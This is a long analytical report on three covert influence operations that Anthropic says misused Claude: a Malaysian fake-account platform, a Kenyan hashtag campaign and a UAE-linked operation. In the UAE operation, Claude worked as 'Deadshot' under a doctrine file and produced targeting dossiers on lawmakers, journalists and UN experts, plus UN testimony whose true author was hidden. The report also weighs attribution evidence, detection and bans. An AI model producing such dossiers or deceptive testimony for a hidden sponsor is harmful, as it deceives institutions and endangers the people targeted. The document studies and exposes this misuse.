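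Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can speak too, if the UN's Economic and Social Council has granted them a form of accreditation called consultative status. An accredited group registers a speaker for a debate, and the speaker usually gets two minutes or less. Small groups without accreditation often arrange to speak through one that has it. Delegates learn from this procedure which organisation a speaker represents, but not who wrote the speech.

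Such speakers matter because they may be the only people in the room who have direct knowledge of a war and do not answer to a government. The 62nd session, which the UAE operator was preparing for, ended on 8 July 2026. Sudan and Palestine were the only Arab situations it discussed separately, according to CIHRS's *As Human Rights Council Turns 20, Sudan and Palestine Remain Exceptions*. The video record of the Sudan debate on 15 June, in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 62* (2026), lists four main speakers: a senior UN human rights official, the head of the fact-finding mission, Sudan's attorney general and an NGO representative. No evidence connects the NGO representative with the operation, but the list shows that an NGO can have a prominent place in a debate.

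### Deadshot and the doctrine file

Anthropic found that one person ran the whole operation from their own private platform, where Claude worked under the name "Deadshot". Deadshot was an assistant for the operator, unlike the personas in Anthropic's 2025 case, which were invented social media users who talked to the public.

The platform's setup included a master doctrine file that gave Claude its mission in hundreds of sessions. The mission was "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

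A language model normally starts each session without information from earlier ones, unless the software around it supplies that information. Someone who relies on single prompts therefore has to explain each time who the opponent is, which arguments to use and what to leave out, and the results will vary with the explanation.

Suppose the operator asks for a two-page brief on the week's fighting in Sudan. Claude would probably write a neutral summary if it had no other instructions, but the doctrine file turns the request into one for a brief that serves the campaign. A speech written a month later would start from the same mission, so the two would probably support each other even if the operator had forgotten what the brief said.

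The file also exposed the operator's purpose, because it repeated the mission in each session. Anyone who read one session could tell what all of them were for. Without the file, a request to profile a member of the European Parliament looks like ordinary research, and a careful person could have sent hundreds of such requests without revealing why.

Claude apparently did the work anyway. Anthropic describes refusals in the Malaysian case but mentions none in this one. The wording of the mission may partly explain why. Several governments openly want to dismantle the Brotherhood, and a think tank could lawfully use Claude to argue for that. The deception was the operator's plan to publish the results under false identities.

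Claude used the doctrine and a topic in the news to produce intelligence-style briefs, reports, testimony and lists of people to target. The operator prepared several of these for senior UAE officials, which is one reason Anthropic links the operation to the UAE government.

### Influencer accounts and a copied Swiss organisation

The most public part of the operation was a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts. Unlike the fake accounts in Malaysia, which mainly raised view counts, these had to persuade followers that a particular person held the opinions and was worth listening to. In internal reports, the operator described the network's "independence" as its "greatest strategic asset", although a single source funded and coordinated it.

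It is not clear how many of the 300 influencers were real people. Sergie (2026), in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*, calls the accounts fake, which suggests the influencers were invented. Anthropic's word, "inauthentic", could also cover real people who hid that they were being paid. Central funding would fit either case, since invented accounts may need advertising and real influencers expect fees.

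Middle East Eye's *Rise of Emirati dis-influencers*, an earlier opinion article by the academic Marc Owen Jones, describes influencers with a similar message. They present themselves as independent reformers while praising the UAE and attacking the Brotherhood. At least eight of them published books between July and September 2025, all through the same publisher. Jones thinks AI wrote much of the text, because the books have formulaic structures and almost no sources. He thinks they were meant to make search engines and chatbots treat the influencers as published authors. Anthropic does not connect this group with the 300 accounts, so the two may share only their politics.

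The operator also used a front NGO that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. It published human rights reports that Anthropic describes as "state-authored". A journalist who looked up the name could find a genuine group with real staff and earlier publications, whereas an invented organisation would have little more than a new website. A Swiss identity also suited the subject because the UN Human Rights Council meets in Geneva and many human rights groups have offices there.

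These two lines of work could have supported each other. If the front NGO published a report on Islamists in Sudan, the influencers could quote it as the finding of a Swiss human rights group, and readers would think that an independent source and independent commentators agreed. Anthropic found that the social media network amplified the operation's content, but it does not trace any specific NGO report to the accounts.

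### Files on lawmakers, journalists and UN experts

The operator built a detailed personal file on each of 18 of the European Parliament's 720 members and a number of prominent journalists. The choice of so few members suggests the operator picked people for a reason, although Anthropic does not give the criteria.

European lawmakers were worth studying because the EU had so far avoided blaming the UAE by name. Human Rights Watch complained in June, in *Why Isn’t the EU Calling Out the UAE for Its Role* (2026), that EU statements on Sudan referred only to "external actors". A government that wanted to keep the wording vague would need to know which lawmakers were pressing to change it and which might resist.

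Anthropic calls the files on politicians and journalists "targeting lists" but does not describe their contents. Lobbying firms keep notes on politicians' votes and interests, so the files alone don't show that the operator meant to smear anyone. The inclusion of journalists is more worrying, since they don't vote on legislation. The operator might have used the files to offer stories to friendly reporters or to look for ways to discredit hostile ones.

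In 2023, the French news site Mediapart reported that Alp Services, a Swiss private intelligence firm, had compiled similar dossiers on prominent Muslim politicians, journalists and activists in Europe. Emirati intelligence allegedly directed the work, which led to smear campaigns that falsely tied people to the Muslim Brotherhood, according to DAWN. Alp Services had staff and charged fees, whereas in the 2026 case one person used Claude to do similar research alongside four other lines of work. Anthropic has not linked the two operations.

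The operator also compiled dossiers on Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic calls these "counter-accountability" dossiers, meaning they were a response to people whose job is to hold governments to account. A government can openly dispute the facts in a rapporteur's report, as Matar did with Sudan's accusations. But if a dossier persuades diplomats that the rapporteur is biased, they may disregard the report even if no one has shown that it is wrong.

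Anthropic says the operators invented allegations in the Malaysian dossiers, but it does not say this about the files on the rapporteurs. Those files could consist of accurate quotations and old social media posts, selected to make an expert look partisan. Such a file would still be an attempt to undermine the expert, and it would be harder to rebut than false allegations.

Anthropic does not name the rapporteurs, lawmakers, journalists or Swiss organisation. This avoids drawing attention to whatever the files contain about them, but outsiders also cannot compare the targets with the people who had criticised the UAE.

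### Two speeches for the Human Rights Council

The operator's remaining work was testimony for the 62nd session, which is the clearest example of how the operator made one side's message look like independent evidence.

The operator had Claude write a complete speech for each of two named people who were supposed to speak. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, so delegates would have heard two people speaking for a group from the country at war. Neither speech was allowed to mention the UAE.

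Anthropic has not published the speeches, but a hypothetical one shows why that restriction was useful. A speaker might describe abuses by Islamist fighters on the army's side and ask the Council to investigate them. Even if every word were true, the speech would support the UAE's argument that its Sudanese accuser has extremist links, and it would take up some of the debate's limited time that could otherwise go to the RSF's suppliers. Leaving out the UAE kept delegates from wondering why a Sudanese rights group was defending it.

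This testimony was deceptive because its author worked for a hidden interest and left out the UAE to conceal that interest. Leaving out the UAE would not be deceptive by itself, since an honest witness might have no reason to mention it. Nor would helping a witness draft testimony, which many NGOs do. Anthropic concludes that the material served "a party to the Sudan conflict" but does not say whether that means the RSF or the UAE, which denies taking part in the war.

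The arrangement would have hidden from the Council who wrote the speeches, whose interests they served, and that both came from the same author. A listener reasonably takes similar accounts from two witnesses as support for each other, but here the similarity would have come from the operator giving Claude the same doctrine twice.

By contrast, when Matar replied to Sudan at the 61st session, everyone in the room knew that an Emirati diplomat was speaking.

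The speakers would have needed an accredited organisation to get a place on the list, and Anthropic does not say whether the Sudanese group had that status or how the operator planned to get around the requirement. It is also not known whether the two individuals had agreed to take part or knew who was writing for them. Nor is it clear whether anyone gave the speeches. Anthropic mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its overview of trends, but in its account of this case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

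The Sudanese organisation stood to lose from the plan whether or not it succeeded. In a joint statement in ISHR's *HRC62*, NGOs that took part in the session said that the Council needs the "active, safe and unhindered participation of civil society". A group that documents abuses in a war needs delegates to believe that its statements are its own. Anthropic has not named the organisation, so delegates can't tell which Sudanese group's past statements to check and may become more suspicious of all Sudanese groups.

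## Who was behind each operation, and how strong is the evidence?

Attribution means judging who ran, ordered or paid for an operation, and these may be three different parties. In the earlier example, an employee of the marketing firm types the complaints about late buses, the firm organises the work, and the bus company pays. An AI provider that could read the employee's sessions would know what the employee wrote and might learn the firm's name from an email address or a payment card, but it would learn about the bus company only if somebody mentioned it.

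Anthropic does not name the person who used the account in any of the three cases. In some cases it says more than in others about who organised or ordered the work.

| Operation | Who used the account | Who organised the work | Who ordered or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Unnamed | "Clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | No client named |
| Kenya | One person, known only by marketing names | Not identified | Not identified, but "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition |
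| UAE | One unnamed person | The same person | Linked with "high confidence" to unnamed UAE officials |

### The Istanbul company and its denial

Anthropic says that the Malaysian platform had clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri and that the company sold access to it. The second claim is more serious because selling access would make the company itself responsible, while a link could come from an employee moonlighting or a customer renting the company's servers. Anthropic does not explain what evidence supports either claim.

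Anthropic explains its reasoning more fully elsewhere in the report. The people working for three Iranian state bodies repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there. Their documents had official footers, and investigators confirmed some of their roles through public sources. In the French case, about 70 apparently independent news sites shared the same hosting setup, which let Anthropic connect them to a single account. The evidence about the Istanbul company may be just as good, since Anthropic had the operator's own documentation, but readers have to trust Anthropic on that.

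BBS Teknoloji had rejected the allegations by the day after Anthropic's report, according to the headline of 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports that the company blamed the accusation on a similarity of names.

It is unclear whether two firms share the name. "Bilişim Teknolojileri" means "information technologies" and "Teknoloji" means "technology", so these could be the long and short forms of one company's name. If there is only one company, its denial contradicts Anthropic, although its managers might not know what an employee had been doing. If there are two, Anthropic may have meant the other one, or it may have confused them. Only such confusion would undermine the attribution.

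Samanyolu Haber's *Türkiye bağlantılı şirketten Malezya seçimlerinde akıl almaz oyunlar* (2026) reports that BBS advertises cybersecurity services for public bodies, banks, and the energy, aviation and telecommunications sectors, and does not name its public-sector customers. Such a firm could plausibly have built a product that posed as defensive cyber intelligence. But the uncertainty over names affects this evidence too, because Samanyolu Haber may have looked at the wrong company.

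### A million views for the Prime Minister

Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of the sitting Prime Minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Bianet begins its article by describing the whole operation as supporting him. Other evidence points towards the government side. A dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior government official's account, and the invented dossiers attacked an opposition politician.

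The views would have helped Anwar, but the request does not show who wanted them. His cooperation would not have been necessary, because anyone can direct fake traffic at a public post. The request could have come from his staff, a supporter acting alone, or the platform's own team. The team had a possible motive, because the operator was seeking a government contract and a sudden rise in the Prime Minister's view count would have made a good demonstration. Anthropic does not say who wrote the request or whether the operator was passing on someone else's order.

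Two Turkish outlets make the question of who was behind the operation sound more settled than Anthropic's account does. 12punto reports that Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government had commissioned it. Samanyolu Haber reports that Anthropic stressed that it could not identify who had made the request. Neither statement appears in Anthropic's account.

Anthropic says of other operations that it found no evidence that any government directed the French agency, and no proof that the Awami League directed or funded the Bangladeshi network. It doesn't say whether the Prime Minister ordered the work in the Malaysian case, and that omission isn't evidence either way.

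12punto also combines two separate findings. It says Anthropic could not verify whether the platform had generated the million views requested for Anwar, but Anthropic's warning about unverifiable numbers concerns the dashboard totals for the senior official, whom Anthropic does not name. That official could be Anwar, though the published account doesn't establish it.

### The contract sought from the regulator

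The operator also tried to win a contract with the MCMC, the communications regulator. Anthropic "found no evidence that this pursuit succeeded", which is weaker than finding that it failed. The operator might have used Claude to draft a proposal, but the negotiations and any signing would have taken place in meetings and emails that Anthropic could not see. Anthropic mentions no rejection letter or message from the operator complaining about losing the bid, either of which would be better evidence that it failed.

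The lack of evidence that the operator won the contract is itself some evidence that they didn't. An operator who had won it would probably have started adapting the platform for the MCMC, and would probably have used Claude to do so, because they had used Claude to build so much of the rest.

The MCMC issued a denial on 11 September, the day after Anthropic published its report. The regulator should know whether it signed a contract, but it also has a reason to distance itself from a platform that ran a thousand fake accounts. Its records could help settle the question, because a contract normally produces approvals, invoices and payments. A sales approach is harder to rule out, since a single employee might have taken a meeting that nobody recorded. A Malaysian inquiry that might have looked into this has stalled.

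Even a signed contract would not prove that the MCMC wanted an influence operation, because an official could have mistaken a platform labelled as defensive for a monitoring service. Samanyolu Haber notes that nobody has disclosed what services the contract would have covered or how far any talks went.

### The unidentified client in Kenya

Anthropic knows less about who was behind the Kenyan operation. It knows the operator's marketing names but not their real identity. It found no evidence of government involvement and thinks the operation was probably entirely domestic. It calls the operation "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition" because the posts favoured the administration and used particular hashtags, but it has not identified the organisation responsible.

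"Aligned" describes which side the posts took, not whether anyone in the coalition knew about them. The operator's work for shops makes a paying political client more likely, since someone who sells posts to retailers may well sell them to politicians too. That client could have been someone in Energy Minister Opiyo Wandayi's ministry, a party official, a business owner hoping for favours, or another agency that had subcontracted the job. Alternatively, the operator may have written the political posts unpaid, as samples to show future clients.

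An official contact briefed John, Amnesty International's anonymous source. This shows how a client in Kenya might place such an order, but it isn't evidence that anyone did so in this case.

The lack of evidence of government involvement is only a weak reason to think there was none. If a client chose the messages, it probably gave them to the operator by phone or on a messaging app, and the operator could then have given them to Claude without saying where they came from. Anthropic would have seen the same thing whether the messages came from a minister's office or from the operator.

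Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI warned it that people were again using OpenAI's service for activity OpenAI had already acted against. This warning makes it less likely that Anthropic mistook ordinary marketing for a covert campaign, but it does not show who paid for the posts.

In the Kenyan case, Anthropic says it removed the account "and the organization behind it", although it had not identified the organisation responsible. It may be using "organization" as its business software does, to mean the unit that holds user accounts and billing details, which even someone working alone can have. If so, Anthropic closed the operator's whole customer unit as well as a single login.

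The phrase could also be standard wording, since Anthropic uses almost the same words about the Central African operation, where it had linked the user to a named Russian influence organisation. Or Anthropic may have blocked a marketing business that it knew only by its trading name. On any of these readings, removal means losing access to Claude. Anthropic has no power to close a Kenyan company, and a client who had never used Claude would have lost only the use of a supplier's Claude account.

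### What links the UAE operation to officials

Anthropic says it linked the UAE operation to government officials with "high confidence". In American intelligence reports, that phrase means that analysts have good information and sound reasons for a judgement, not that they are certain. Anthropic doesn't explain what standard it used in this case. Elsewhere, it reports only "low confidence" that an operator who spied on Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body acting directly.

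Anthropic's main evidence about the UAE is that the doctrine file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and that the operator prepared several documents for direct delivery to such officials. Anthropic also found that the operator funded the network of influencer accounts.

The doctrine file is good evidence of what the operator intended, because it was a private working document. Framing the UAE would have required adding the officials' names and also doing hundreds of sessions of work useful to the UAE, in the hope that Anthropic would read them. It is more plausible that a consultant produced the material unasked, hoping the officials would pay for more. Naming officials as recipients shows that the operator wanted them to read the work, but not that they ordered or received it.

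The funding makes it less likely that an unpaid enthusiast ran the operation, since 300 influencer accounts could be expensive to run. But Anthropic doesn't say how much the operator spent or where the money came from. A transfer from a ministry would be much stronger evidence of government involvement than payments from a personal bank card.

Anthropic sometimes uses stronger language than this evidence supports. In its heading for the case, it calls the operation "UAE-directed", which means someone in the state gave instructions. It also describes the front NGO's reports as "state-authored". Al-Monitor and Sergie both used "UAE-linked" in their headlines, which fits the published evidence better. Anthropic may have messages or account details that show an official giving orders, but the evidence it has published shows only that someone was working for the UAE's benefit and writing for senior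 officials.

The published account also does not make clear whether the operator was an official, a contractor's employee or a freelancer. The answer affects who was responsible. If the operator worked in a ministry, the state was running the operation itself, even if the minister knew nothing about it. If the operator was a freelancer, investigators would need to know whether an official gave instructions or only accepted finished reports.

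The UAE has repeatedly denied supporting the Rapid Support Forces, but this doesn't establish who was behind the Claude account. Even if the denials are true, an Emirati official could have commissioned a covert campaign to protect the country's reputation.

### What outsiders can check

The Malaysian operation is the easiest of the three to investigate from outside, because Anthropic published a table of indicators that others can search for, including web domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. According to *Yapay Zeka Şirketi, Malezya Seçimlerini Manipüle Ettiği İddiasında Bulundu* (Kalaycı, 2026), many of the fake accounts dated from 17 May 2026. That was a week after someone registered the domain of Malaysia Pulse, the platform's news site. Opening many accounts on the same day suggests that one team created them, and researchers can check the dates on any profiles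 that are still online.

The code repositories could be more useful for testing the link to BBS. A repository stores a program's history, often including the name or email address of the programmer who made each change. An address belonging to a BBS employee would give outsiders independent evidence for part of Anthropic's claim, while one belonging to a different company with a similar name would support the denial. Neither would identify the client, who could have bought the service without touching the code.

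Outsiders have less evidence to check for the other two operations. For the Kenyan operation, researchers can search X for the hashtags about electricity prices and look for accounts that posted together. For the UAE operation, Anthropic describes a campaign on 4 June 2026 in which X accounts used the hashtag #SudanIslamists and posted almost identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. The images and posting times could show that these accounts were coordinated, but not who funded them or whether Claude was used for the posts.

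The people and organisations that Anthropic leaves unnamed could also help check its claims. The Swiss organisation could compare the front NGO's reports with its own publications, and the two intended speakers at the Human Rights Council could say whether anyone had approached them. Anthropic may have contacted some of them privately, but outsiders don't know whom to ask.

Anthropic has not published most of the evidence about sponsors, including the operators' instructions, the doctrine file and the account records. Early press coverage of the Malaysian platform doesn't supply it, because Koh, Bianet and the Turkish outlets largely repeat Anthropic's findings.

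Anthropic had stronger outside support in two other cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off to the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved. In a surveillance case, Anthropic linked an account to the commercial intelligence vendor S2T, and the activity closely matched a product brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had uncovered in 2023. Anthropic reports no comparable outside confirmation of who was responsible for the Malaysian, Kenyan and UAE operations.

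### Anthropic as witness and vendor

Anthropic is the main source of information about these operations, and it also sells the product that the operators misused. It chose which cases and details to publish, and it may benefit from appearing to be a capable investigator, since a report about catching the operators can reassure customers and governments that it watches for abuse. A case linked to a foreign government is also likely to attract more attention than one about an unknown freelancer.

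But some of what Anthropic disclosed is embarrassing. Claude helped build a network of a thousand fake accounts and worked through hundreds of sessions under a doctrine file that openly stated the campaign's mission. Anthropic could have left those details out if it wanted only to advertise its safeguards. It also admits that it did not identify the organisation responsible in Kenya, and it took a legal risk by naming a private company in Istanbul, which could sue if the accusation were false.

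These points make deliberate invention unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against an honest mistake, such as confusing two companies with similar names or treating a consultant's ambitions as a government's orders. Someone outside Anthropic would have to see more of the evidence to rule out such mistakes.

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish everything. The Malaysian material may include voters' personal records, and the UAE material includes the files on lawmakers and journalists. Releasing the Malaysian dossiers would spread the invented allegations to a much larger audience. Publishing the full instructions could give other operators a template and show them what Anthropic's detection systems look for.

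Ordinary users also have an interest in what Anthropic publishes, because they tell Claude about their health, work and families. If the company published whole conversations whenever it suspected misuse, a wrongly accused user could lose their privacy before they could respond. Data protection laws may also limit what Anthropic can release, especially about people whom an operator discussed without their knowledge.

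Anthropic could still describe its evidence more precisely. It could say whether the link to BBS came from a payment, an email address or a document, much as it explained its reasoning about the Iranian bodies. It could also let an independent researcher read edited records under a confidentiality agreement. Without publishing the names, the researcher could confirm that the doctrine file named senior UAE officials and check whether any messages showed those officials giving orders.

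The dispute over the Istanbul company's name should be simpler to resolve. Anthropic could publish the company's trade registry number or official website to show whether it meant the firm that issued the denial. Doing so would not reveal anything a user had typed into Claude.

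## How did Anthropic find and stop the operations?

Anthropic found the Malaysian platform and the UAE operation through its own monitoring, and the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI. It closed the accounts in all three cases. But all three operations had material online by then or soon afterwards, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove anything from X, YouTube or a website.

### How each case came to light

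Anthropic says it identified the Malaysian account through "internal detections" and the UAE operation through "internal investigations", but it doesn't define either phrase. "Detections" probably means software that flags suspicious use, since Anthropic says it trains its systems to recognise signs that someone is preparing a campaign. "Investigations" suggests that analysts were already looking into something, such as a region or a related account.

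The Malaysian operators' requests contained a lot for such software to detect, because few honest customers need a thousand social media accounts that can avoid detection. The UAE operator's requests would have stood out less. That operator loaded the same doctrine file into hundreds of sessions before losing access, and Anthropic doesn't say how long this took.

The Kenyan case began when OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about returning offenders on OpenAI's service. Anthropic then looked for coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Kenya and found the operator's account. Anthropic doesn't say what details the tip included. OpenAI might have passed on a hashtag, an email address or some sample posts, any of which Anthropic could have searched for in its own records.

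Without the tip, Anthropic might have taken the account for an ordinary marketing business, which it partly was. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT accounts generated batches of short comments, usually with hashtags, that a range of accounts posted on X before Rwanda's election. OpenAI's first lead came from researchers at Clemson University in the United States, who had published a report on the activity.

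### What Claude refused

Claude refused or partly refused the Malaysian operators' requests at several points. It did so after recognising one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. These refusals alone did not end the operators' work.

Anthropic mentions no refusals in the Kenyan case, even though the operator explicitly told Claude to make the posts look spontaneous. The content may explain the difference. A post thanking a minister for cheaper electricity is harmless if a real supporter writes it, but a false accusation against a named person can do harm whoever publishes it. Claude also refused to help the Russian operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

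A user whose request is refused can keep working until the company closes the account, and their other requests can help investigators. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and those requests helped OpenAI conclude that the effort was large and sustained. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's refusals helped it detect the Malaysian platform.

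### From a closed account to shared indicators

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so the company can ban an operator without proving that any post was false or that anyone broke the law. After the ban, it can use what it found in the account to look for the rest of the operation.

In an invented example, an operator gives Claude an error message that contains a server's address. An investigator looks up which websites use that server and finds a little-known news site. The investigator then checks who shares the site's articles on X and finds forty accounts that were all created in the same week. Other companies can now search for the server address, the website and the forty account names as indicators of the operation.

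Anthropic also builds detection for what it calls an operation's "behavioral signature", a pattern of use that might reveal an operator who returns under a new name or email address. For the Kenyan operator, that pattern could combine batches of exactly 50 posts, a character count for each post and an instruction to make them look spontaneous. Marketing staff often want 50 short posts too, so a system that looked only for that number would flag many innocent customers.

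Anthropic needs to recognise behaviour as well as accounts. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects them to try to open more.

Anthropic says in general terms that it strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats that qualification. The accounts of the three operations do not all mention the same steps.

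| Step | Malaysia | Kenya | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic found it | Internal detections | OpenAI's tip, then an internal investigation | Internal investigations |
| Closed the account or accounts | Yes | Yes, and "the organization behind it" | Yes |
| Mapped the wider operation from recovered traces | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Built detection for the same behaviour | Says only that it used indicators to disrupt future misuse | Yes | Yes |
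| Published a list of indicators | Yes | No | No |
| Shared indicators with other companies | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned | Yes |

Anthropic did not necessarily skip a step that the accounts leave out. For example, X could use the Malaysian indicators without a private message once Anthropic had published them. It is less clear what Anthropic gave to governments, because none of the three accounts names an authority that received anything. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a Danish fact-checking site's version of an AFP story, reported on 18 November that Malaysia had asked Anthropic for information. Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reported that the country's communications regulator was still waiting for a response five days later.

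### Did Anthropic act before the operations started?

Anthropic argues that it can often intervene before an operation "gets off the ground" because it sees the preparation. It does not say when it banned the three operations, but other dates show that it did not stop the Malaysian and UAE operations from going public.

Someone registered the domain of Malaysia Pulse, the fake news site, on 10 May 2026. The operation's YouTube channel posted its only video a few weeks later. The ban probably came after the site opened, since Claude was rewriting the site's articles. If so, the operators could have kept using Claude for up to 16 weeks after registering the domain, because Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August.

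In the UAE case, X accounts ran the #SudanIslamists campaign on 4 June. Whether Anthropic closed the operator's account before or after that date, the ban did not prevent the campaign.

The date of the ban matters more for the speeches written for the UN Human Rights Council, which debated Sudan on 15 June. A ban in May might have interrupted the drafting, but one in July would have come after the debate.

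The Kenyan operator had also moved beyond drafting, as Anthropic found clusters of fake accounts promoting material about Energy Minister Opiyo Wandayi. The posts about electricity prices probably date from June or later, so Anthropic probably closed the account between June and August 2026, about a year before the general election. That was early relative to the election, but the campaign was already under way. The same is true in Malaysia if the next election takes place in 2027 or early 2028.

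Anthropic also uses "early" in this looser sense when describing the French advertising agency. It says it disrupted the agency before its fake news sites could build an authentic audience, but by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles. The ban on S2T, the surveillance vendor, is a better example of stopping something in preparation. Anthropic banned S2T's account in June 2026, when the platform was at the pilot stage, and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages of its system against real targets.

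### What a ban leaves in place

A ban ends the operators' access to Claude, but they can keep what they have already made with it. Most functions of the Malaysian dashboards and account-management tools could run without a language model. The operators could also keep the voter data, the code, the dossiers, the website and the thousand X accounts. Rewriting more articles would require another model or a human writer. Repairing the software when X changed its site would probably take longer without Claude, which would be a real burden for a small team.

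The Kenyan operator kept any posts already copied out of Claude and any accounts and influencers that had been spreading them. The UAE operator would still have the files on lawmakers, the finished speeches and the doctrine file. The operator ran the "Deadshot" assistant on a private platform and could have given the same instructions to another company's model.

Some material can appear after a ban. The Bangladeshi operator had a program that scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead, so a video queued the day before Anthropic closed the account could have appeared weeks later.

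Operators often use several AI services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that a growing number of the people OpenAI caught seemed to do this. One of them ran a Russian campaign that OpenAI had first exposed in 2024 and that looked like the work of a marketing company. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operator returned to ChatGPT and also tried to make YouTube videos with other companies' tools.

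Even if every AI company banned an operator, the operator could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developers of these models cannot see what users are doing or cut them off. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, in the Malian surveillance case, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on models installed on its owner's premises, so banning the consultant did not affect it. Writing 50 short posts is easy for a language model, so the Kenyan operator might lose little by switching to an open-weight one.

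An operation may also have people who can do the work without AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, had produced much of its published research themselves. OpenAI could close the operatives' accounts, but that did not stop the employees from writing.

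### What other companies did

X was in the best position to act, because it hosted the Malaysian accounts, the Kenyan posts and the #SudanIslamists campaign. Anthropic does not say, and no public evidence shows, whether X removed any of them, whether YouTube closed the Malaysian channel, or whether the hosting companies took down Malaysia Pulse.

Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) records that in April the company closed a network of 93 YouTube channels with a similar political message. Their Indonesian and Malay content supported Malaysia's government and criticised a Malaysian political party. The bulletin does not name an operator or a country of origin. Google closed the channels before Malaysia Pulse's domain was registered, and the channel that Anthropic found posted its first video after the registration, so it could not have been among them. The bulletin ends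 in June and would not show a later removal. It has no entry for a campaign linked to Kenya or the UAE.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes nine networks in its case studies, none of which were run from Turkey, Kenya or the UAE. One Iranian network targeted Kenya and Sudan among other countries, and one Russian network praised the UAE government, but Meta does not connect either with the people Anthropic caught. Much of the three operations' known activity was on X, which Meta does not own.

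The closest match to the Malaysian business in Meta's report is an influence-for-hire network from Israel, which probably worked for several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Many were automated and used AI to write relevant comments under the network's main pages, to make those pages seem popular and reach more people.

Every network in the report used generative AI in some form, but Meta still found them through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. It considers these methods effective against operations that use AI. X could look for the same kinds of evidence in the Malaysian network without having to decide whether Claude wrote a particular post.

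OpenAI, whose tip exposed the Kenyan operator, also published several cases in 2026, but those from June, August and October concern other actors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers the Russian research centre and an Iranian network of fake journalists. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes another OpenAI case, in which a user who was probably Russian wrote material for Facebook pages posing as news outlets in Kenya and other African countries. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks its Kenyan case was entirely domestic.

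In an earlier case, OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) linked posts and articles about Ghana's 2024 presidential election to a company with offices in the UAE and Ghana. The material supported the vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, and criticised his opponent. This case has no known connection to the operator who wrote about Sudan.

An AI company and a social network can act against the same operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank. OpenAI also gave information to Meta, which found and removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Anthropic says it shared indicators from the UAE case in the same way, but no social network has publicly reported removing accounts as a result.

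## Did the operations reach or sway anyone?

There is no public evidence that any of the three operations changed anyone's mind, and very little that they reached a real audience. Anthropic says that most of the influence content it found across all nine cases drew little or no engagement from real people. But it did not measure opinions in any of the three cases, and its ratings of how far the material spread are sometimes inconsistent.

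### Output, exposure, engagement and opinion

*Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, EU DisinfoLab's comparison of methods for assessing influence operations, points out that researchers use several overlapping terms for what an operation achieves. It helps to separate four measures: output, exposure, engagement and opinion change. In the invented example of the bus company, suppose the forty fake accounts publish 400 complaints about the rival's buses, which are the output. If 3,000 residents see at least one complaint, that is exposure, and if 50 of them reply or share, that is engagement. Opinion changes only if some residents come to think worse of the rival.

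A large number at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The 400 complaints may go unread, or all 50 replies may come from residents who think the complaints are fake.

| | Malaysia | Kenya | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | About 1,000 accounts, a news site and one video; no total for posts or articles | Batches of 50 posts; no total | About 300 accounts, two speeches and files on 18 lawmakers; no total for posts |
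| Exposure | Only the operator's own view counts | No figures | No figures |
| Engagement | Only the operator's own counts of likes | No figures | No figures |
| Changed opinion | No measurement | No measurement | No measurement |

### The ratings for Malaysia and Kenya

The Malaysian dashboard's view counts don't reliably measure exposure because they include artificial views, which should be counted as output. Even if X confirmed the totals, it would have to subtract the artificial views before anyone could tell how many Malaysians had seen the posts.

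Inflated counts make a politician look popular and might also lead X's software to recommend a post more widely. Anthropic doesn't report evidence that either effect reached real users.

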